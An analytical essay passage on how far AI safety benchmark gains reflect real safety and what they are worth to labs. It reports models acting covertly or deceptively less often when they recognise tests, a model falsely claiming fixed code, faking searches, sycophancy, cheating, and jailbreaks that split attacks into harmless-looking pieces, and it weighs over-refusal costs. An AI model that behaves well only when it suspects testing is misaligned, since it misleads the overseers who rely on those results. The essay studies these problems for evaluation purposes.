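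Recognition of the test is harder to rule out as an explanation. The training made the models more likely to notice they were being evaluated. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed thoughts about being tested and less common if they added them.

Test recognition could explain the whole improvement only if o3 recognised almost every test after training. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and acts covertly 13% of the time when it doesn't. Even if it had recognised none of the tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97% of them afterwards to reach a failure rate of 0.4%. That seems unlikely, so the training probably made o3 less deceptive, but by less than the scores suggest.

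The results from realistic chats support the same reading. In these conversations, which were representative of real use, a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The training cut deception in them by a factor of about 2, compared with about 30 on the covert action tests. OpenAI says that the two kinds of test use different methods and aren't directly comparable, and that it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the models recognized the covert action tests as tests. A developer with only those tests would have seen a safety score of 99.6% and might have concluded that almost nothing was left to fix.

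OpenAI also found that ordinary capability training, unrelated to scheming, made models more likely to recognise tests. Safety scores could therefore rise from one generation to the next even if nobody spent more on safety.

By 2026, models could easily identify most ordinary tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test, and mislabeled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It often cited simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

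A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 wrote explicitly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The true share could be higher, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect its behaviour.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models cautious on every item, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that cuts the odds of failure by a factor of about 5.4, enough to turn a 5% failure rate into about 1%. A model that became equally cautious only when it detected a test could produce the same gain without changing how it responds to real users.

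*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, found a smaller effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% when it didn't. If the model suspected a test in half of these tasks, its measured failure rate would be 31.5%, but it would fail 39% of the time in settings that raised no suspicion.

That comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the robot safer, because an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, then poured the liquid anyway. *SayDo* concludes that evaluation awareness doesn't seem to affect outcomes systematically.

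Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models are also more likely to comply when they think the test measures their capabilities. A developer that reports only how often its model noticed a test therefore doesn't show whether noticing made the model more or less careful.

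Nayan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a study of 37 open-weight models. Of these, 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance, but even the best did so only moderately well. How well a model detected tests was mostly unrelated to how much its behaviour changed, so a developer can't use a single awareness score to judge how far to trust the safety results.

### Gains that reach real users

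Some improvements on tests carry over to real use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, GPT-5's standard model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

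The live result rules out the worst case, in which the model improved only on the test's own messages. The model recognizing the test is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since real users wrote the live messages. The proportional drop in live use was slightly larger than the test predicted.

But this was a favourable case, because the test messages resembled real ones and sycophancy was common enough to measure in a modest sample. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, so the model might have learned both to be less sycophantic and to get good scores in other ways. If a similar scorer judged the live answers, the live result wouldn't show whether this had happened.

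The scores were also far from the ceiling. When a behaviour is common, training can remove many failures of the same kind. The few failures that remain at 99% may have little in common with each other or with those already removed. The sycophancy result is good evidence that a large drop in failures on a realistic test can carry over to real use, but only weak evidence that a half-point gain near the top will.

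Williams and colleagues tested more directly whether scores predict how a model behaves after release. They compared two ways of forecasting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI replaced one GPT-5 model with the next. One used scores on hard prompts like those in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. The other used OpenAI's simulation of ordinary traffic, in which the new model writes replies in past conversations.

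When the real frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, forecasts from the hard prompts were right about the direction 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Forecasts from the simulated conversations were right 92% of the time. The sample was probably small, since these percentages match 7 and 12 correct forecasts out of 13. With so few cases, the hard prompts could still be moderately useful, but these results give little reason to think that a higher score on them means a lower failure rate in real use.

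For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. A halving of the failure rate would count as a change of that size, but a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% wouldn't.

Outside researchers can use the same method with less accuracy. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Its estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 with recent private data. An outsider could use the public-data version to check whether a claimed tenfold improvement is plausible, but not to confirm most gains near the top of a benchmark.

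### Risks that the scores leave out

A model can improve on every test a developer runs without reducing the risks that matter most. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues found that 170 (81%) test only for risks defined in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of known kinds of risk, and only two are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

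Testing known risks is sensible, since those are the ones people have reason to worry about, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of safety in general. Only 72 of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out. The 79% that rely on pass/fail scores can't show which failures went away. Of the 36 that grade severity, just 14 give a principled reason for their grades.

OpenAI did not foresee that GPT-5.1 would sometimes use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated review of simulated conversations would have found this behavior before release. Estimating how often it would happen was harder. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated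 environment and the real one.

A model's failure rate can fall while the harm from each failure grows. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 might be judged less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't produce something like a weapon design. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does three times the damage, its score improves but expected harm rises by 50%.

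A recent dispute over how safe Anthropic's models are shows that judgments about safety can depend heavily on capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. The argument combines claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how well safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

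METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

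The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. It also concerns the danger of models pursuing unintended aims rather than of users asking for harmful help. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising safety scores keep the overall risk low. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if their scores stay at 99.5%.

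It may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

### Checking a claimed gain

A developer can check most of this with existing methods. Each check should compare the old and new versions of the model to see whether the improvement persists.

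- Fresh items. As with a saturated test, the tester needs new requests on the same topics, written by people who haven't seen the model's training data.
- Changed wording. The tester keeps the purpose of each request and changes its style, then compares the share of failures removed in each version of the test. Acceptable requests need the same treatment, to catch over-refusal.
- Live prevalence. The developer counts failures in a random sample of real conversations, or in simulated ones before release. For a failure as rare as GPT-5.4's estimated 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs, confirming a halving would take about 100,000 conversations per model.
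- Severity of the remaining failures. Reviewers read the failures of both models without knowing which model produced them, and grade the likely harm.
- Varied signs of a test. The tester runs the same scenario with more and fewer clues that it is artificial. If the new model's advantage shrinks as the clues disappear, some of the gain probably came from recognising the test.

For common harms, live prevalence is probably the most useful of these checks, because it measures the failures that users encounter. It is much less useful for a failure that might happen once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss it, and if the harm is catastrophic, a developer can't wait for the first real case.

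## What the next safety point is worth to a lab

A gain can pass all of these checks and still cost more than it is worth. An uncertain gain can also be worthwhile if the harm it might prevent is severe enough. To decide whether to pursue a gain, a lab has to express the gain and its costs in the same units.

### The decision rule

For harms that add up one by one, the expected net value of a safety improvement is

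net value = (*q* × *N* × Δ*p* × *a* × *S*) − (*C* + *D* + *R*)

- *N* is exposure.
- Δ*p* is the fall in the measured failure rate.
- *a* is the chance that a failure causes harm that would not have happened anyway.
- *S* is the severity of that harm.
- *q* is the probability that the measured fall is real.
- *C*, *D* and *R* are the costs of compute, delay and extra over-refusals.

Suppose a model gets 10 million harmful requests a year, and more safety training would cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. All the figures here are invented.

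| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 million requests × 0.5 points | 50,000 fewer bad answers |
| 2% would have caused new harm | 1,000 harms prevented |
| $1,000 per harm | $1,000,000 |
| 60% chance that the gain is real | $600,000 |
| Compute ($300,000), delay ($100,000) and 100,000 extra refusals at $1 each | −$500,000 |
| Net value | $100,000 |

The training is barely worth its cost. If 1% of bad answers caused new harm instead of 2%, the lab would lose $200,000. A benchmark provides only Δ*p*, and the other terms are usually much less certain.

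A significance test doesn't give *q*. A result that chance would produce only 4% of the time isn't 96% likely to be real, because the likelihood also depends on how plausible the gain was beforehand. When a gain carries over only partly to real use, as may have happened with OpenAI's training against covert actions, the lab should also reduce Δ*p*.

For persistent attackers, the lab should replace *N* × Δ*p* with the fall in the number of attackers who succeed. For catastrophes, it should use the fall in the chance that at least one occurs.

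Holding back a model for another month of safety work postpones its benefits, and if the new model is safer than the old one, users spend that month with the less safe one. *The AI Dilemma*, an online summary and extension of a model by the economist Charles Jones, examines the same tradeoff on a much larger scale, where the question is how much risk of human extinction is acceptable in exchange for faster growth. In the extension, society can pause AI deployment to work on safety, and the economy can grow without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risk, because society gives up less by waiting.

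### Harm that would have happened anyway

The chance of new harm, *a*, depends on what else an attacker could use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

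An attacker whose request Fable 5 refuses could therefore spend $300 on another model. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would prevent little harm from tasks the other model can do equally well.

That reasoning works for one lab acting alone but leads to a bad result for the industry. Suppose two equally capable models are both easy to break. Each lab would be right that fixing only its own model prevents no harm, since attackers would switch to the other, so neither lab fixes its model. Fixing both would prevent all the harm. A shared standard avoids this problem, and FAR.AI proposes one consisting only of defences that some developers already run. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a lab whose model can do dangerous things that no other model can.

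Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 include a case where *a* may be close to zero. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

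If that's right, training Fable 5.1 to refuse such pieces would prevent almost no harm and annoy a lot of programmers. But this is only an expectation, and giving the weaker model the same tasks by itself would be a fairly easy way to test it.

### Harmful answers against extra refusals

The same system card gives enough figures to work through the over-refusal term. With the consumer app's system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Its over-refusal rate rose from 0% to 0.34%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are harmful:

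| Harmful share of a million requests | Harmful answers avoided | Extra refusals | Refusals per harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49 | 3,400 | 70 |
| 1% | 486 | 3,370 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 2,430 | 3,230 | 1.3 |

If an unnecessary refusal costs $1, the average harmful answer must do more than $70 of damage for the prompt to pay for itself at the lowest share, and more than $1.30 at the highest.

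These figures illustrate the method and do not estimate the real trade-off, because neither test set is a sample of live traffic. The table probably overstates refusals, since the acceptable requests all touch on sensitive subjects, which are much more likely to be refused than ordinary ones. It probably overstates harm too, since Anthropic's strict grading flagged many mild answers. Sampling error could shift the ratios by about a quarter, while the unknown share of harmful requests changes them more than fiftyfold.

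The app's prompt caused more extra refusals per harmful answer avoided for the other models in the card. At a harmful share of 0.1%, the figure was about 170 for Claude Opus 5, 220 for Claude Fable 5 and 380 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those models failed less often without the prompt, so it had fewer failures to remove.

The trade also varied by topic for Fable 5.1:

| Topic (single requests) | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal |
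|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | 95.69% → 99.43% | 0% → 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% → 100% | 0% → 0.45% |
| Child safety | 99.90% → 99.98% | 0% → 0.17% |

On disordered eating, the prompt removed most of the failures with no measured increase in over-refusal. On child safety, it raised over-refusal by about two points for each point it added to the rate of harmless responses. These results cover only three topics, and the child safety gain is well within its margin of error. Still, one would expect this pattern near the top of a benchmark, where few failures remain but a model can wrongly refuse just as many acceptable requests.

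The child safety instructions may still be justified, because a child safety failure can be far more serious than one about calorie counts. A lab therefore needs some way to weigh the two kinds of failure against each other.

### Scales for severity

Security teams have long graded software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. AI developers have begun to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. When it re-released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4). A grader scores each jailbreak on four questions:

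- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Graders can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

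Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model would behave the same way, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The first question already accounts for harm that would have happened anyway, so multiplying these levels by *a* in the decision rule would discount that harm twice.

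A lab also needs to convert the levels into amounts of harm. Anthropic describes each level as "several times more serious than the last". Suppose a model has 100 known jailbreaks at level 1 and one at level 4. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, fixing the level 4 jailbreak removes 21% of the total harm. If each is five times as serious, it removes 56%. A lab would need a more exact figure to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

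In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a common CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating covers the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy.

It also matters who applies the scale, because a lab that grades its own failures has an obvious reason to grade them leniently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, complains that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and respond accordingly. Even without the government's involvement, published criteria would help, since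 an outsider could score the same jailbreak and compare the result with the lab's.

### One number for refusals and usefulness

Benchmark makers face the same trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines the two in one score. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the score as a mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first.

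The index draws on five evaluations. One is a version of Scale Labs' FORTRESS. Scale Labs explains that every attack prompt in FORTRESS has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't do well just by refusing anything that mentions explosives. Artificial Analysis wrote another of the evaluations to test whether a model still refuses when users try common jailbreak techniques.

Any weighting implies how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Suppose the index were an ordinary weighted average with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests (an invented figure) and the rest on answering harmless ones. One point on the first would then be worth 2.3 points on the second. If 5% of requests are harmful, one harmful answer would count as much as about 44 needless refusals. If 0.1% are harmful, it would count as much as about 2,300.

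With those weights, the app's system prompt would raise Fable 5.1's score from 96.3 to 99.6, no matter how many of the app's users asked for something harmful. A company relying on the index could therefore make the same choice whether its customers were mostly schoolteachers or included many fraudsters, although the right choice might differ.

Artificial Analysis limits this problem by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. For help with a chemical weapon, it may well be reasonable to count one harmful answer as heavily as hundreds of refusals. The index leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, but Artificial Analysis plans to add more of them. A single set of weights will be much harder to defend for those subjects.

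### When to stop: comparing costs and benefits

Under the decision rule, a lab keeps spending on safety until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. Most economists who have applied this reasoning to AI conclude that society spends far too little.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. If the risk arises within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the US) is worthwhile in most scenarios, even giving no weight to future generations.

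For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes.

These estimates are for society as a whole. A lab pays for all of its safety compute but would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so if it counts only its own losses, it will stop spending too early. The estimates also concern total spending, so even if they are all right, another half point on a saturated benchmark could still be a waste of money.

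Critics can fairly object that this approach's most important inputs are guesses. If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would do $3.4 quadrillion of damage. Spending $10 million would then be worthwhile if it cut the probability of that catastrophe by three in a billion. No test can detect such a small change, so a lab could justify almost any safety project by assuming an effect of that size, or reject it by assuming a slightly smaller one.

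A lab can partly answer the question of what the next safety point is worth by comparing safety projects with each other instead of with doing nothing. If two projects address the same catastrophe, the enormous harm it would cause cancels out, and the lab only has to judge which project reduces its probability more per dollar, which is easier. This comparison doesn't tell the lab how large the whole safety budget should be.

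### When to stop: as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law puts more weight on precaution. Employers must reduce risks so far as is "reasonably practicable", a standard engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if it can show that the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove.

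Suppose a safety measure would prevent $600,000 of expected harm and cost $900,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, ALARP would require the measure at any cost up to $1.8 million.

Anthropic shows a similar preference for caution in its cybersecurity safeguards, although it doesn't describe them in these terms. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" for its classifiers and accepts that they will block some harmless work. It still lets the model look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

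The best objection to ALARP is that it has no clear stopping point. The law sets no single multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and a safety measure that takes little compute may always seem worth adding. Over-refusals make this worse because a classifier that blocks a security engineer may leave a flaw open for longer, whereas miners lose nothing when a mine owner props up a roof. A lab that ignored the harm done by refusing would drift towards a model that refuses everything.

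Supporters of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") can reply that safety engineers rarely begin with a calculation. They start from established good practice and ask what more they could reasonably do. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard could serve as that starting point for AI, since a lab can hardly call a defence impracticable if its competitors already run it. Labs can weigh the harm from refusals against the harm prevented. ALARP is also useful when a lab knows much more than anyone outside it, because the lab has to justify leaving a safeguard out.

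But ALARP is no more a reason to pursue the top of a benchmark than to pursue other ways of reducing risk. Accepting 3,400 extra refusals to avoid 49 mostly mild answers may well be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, while adding a second classifier against weapons requests may not be.

### When to stop: fixed thresholds

Most leading developers have published threshold-based policies for catastrophic harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common approach. A company identifies the most serious risks, decides in advance what level of capability would be dangerous, tests its models against that level, and adds safeguards if a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies have such policies and that new laws increasingly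 use them to hold the companies to account.

Under Anthropic's policy, for example, a model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first but not the second, so it gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

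These thresholds define when a lab must start much more clearly than when it may stop. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commit to measures that would "significantly reduce" the risk. That phrase doesn't set a number, so a lab can't use it to decide whether 99.9% is enough.

A stopping rule would need a limit on the risk itself. Suppose a lab will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, expects a million dangerous requests in that time, and thinks that one failure in 10,000 would lead to disaster. The failure rate then has to be below about one in a million, and establishing this takes three million trials without a failure. If only one failure in a million would lead to disaster, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough, and 30,000 trials without a failure are sufficient. The required failure rate therefore depends on the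 fraction of failures that would lead to disaster, which nobody has measured.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the matters its members were still working out, and concludes that these trade-offs need wide public discussion. A threshold can also leave a lab with no reason to improve further once the lab has met it.

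The main advantage of a fixed limit is that the lab sets it before knowing what the limit will cost. A lab that recalculates costs and benefits a week before a release, with a competitor about to launch, can easily persuade itself that the risk is lower. British regulators address the other weakness by combining approaches. They treat some risks, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a worker being killed, as intolerable except in exceptional circumstances, and apply ALARP to lower risks.

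A similar combination seems sensible for AI. Fixed limits suit catastrophes, where even one failure is unacceptable and commercial pressure is strongest. For frequent, limited harms, such as bad diet advice, cost-benefit comparison works better because a lab can count both the failures and the refusals. ALARP is most useful for serious harms short of catastrophe, whose size the lab can estimate only roughly.

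### Three uses for the same budget

Even when gaining another fraction of a point is worth the compute, a lab may improve safety more by using that compute elsewhere. In tests on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, for example, Fable 5.1 handled 99.30% of single risky requests safely but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations.

If the lab could halve either failure rate for the same money, it would gain 0.35 points on single requests or 20 points on conversations. Halving the single-request rate would prevent as much harm only if single requests were about 57 times as common as such conversations, or their failures about 57 times as harmful.

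That comparison is rough, because the 60% pass rate has a margin of error of 14 points and a single bad reply fails a whole conversation. But even if the failure rate were 26%, the low end of that margin, the second option would still be far ahead.

The app's system prompt had already raised the score on conversations from 60% to 94%, so the users most at risk are probably those of other companies' products that run the model without such safeguards. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar safeguards, and getting more of them to do so might achieve more than another training run and cost far less.

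Sometimes the weaker safeguard protects against a different danger. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs, while attacks seeking help with chemical weapons get past its safeguards on 1.4% of single attempts. The two rates are close, but halving the second is very likely worth more, because help with chemical weapons could do much more damage than cheating on a coding task.

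The remaining option is to spend the money on a better test. A test is worth paying for only if the result could change what the lab does next. Suppose a lab can afford one of two projects, and both cost the same:

- More safety training, which raised the score in a pilot. If the gain is real, the training will prevent $3 million of harm. If the model has only learned the benchmark, it will prevent none.
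- A repair to a weaker safeguard elsewhere, which will certainly prevent $1.2 million of harm.

If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the gain is real, the training is worth $1.5 million on average. That is more than the $1.2 million of harm the repair would prevent, so the lab should choose the training. Now suppose a perfect test could first show whether the gain is real. Half the time the lab would go ahead with the training and prevent $3 million of harm, and half the time it would switch to the repair and prevent $1.2 million. The average is $2.1 million, compared with $1.5 million without the test, so the test is worth up to $600,000.

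Real tests make mistakes. The last column shows what a test is worth if it gives the right answer 80% of the time:

| Chance that the gain is real | Better choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of an 80% accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Repair | $180,000 | $0 |
| 40% | Equal | $720,000 | $432,000 |
| 50% | Training | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | Training | $120,000 | $0 |

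A test is worth the most when the lab is close to undecided. If the lab starts out 90% sure that the gain is real, the imperfect test is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the lab should still think the gain is about 69% likely to be real, and training would still be the better choice. The same test is worth $300,000 to a lab that starts at 50%.

A better test should therefore come first when the current one is saturated, the lab seriously doubts what a gain means, and there is another good use for the money. It should come later, or not at all, when the lab already knows about a bad failure and how to fix it, because the lab can start on the fix without a more precise estimate of the 60%.

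Tests have an advantage that the example leaves out, because a lab can reuse a good one on later models. A test worth $60,000 per model would justify the same $600,000 if the lab used it on ten models. The example also leaves out the time a test takes to build, and a result that arrives after release can't change the decision to release.
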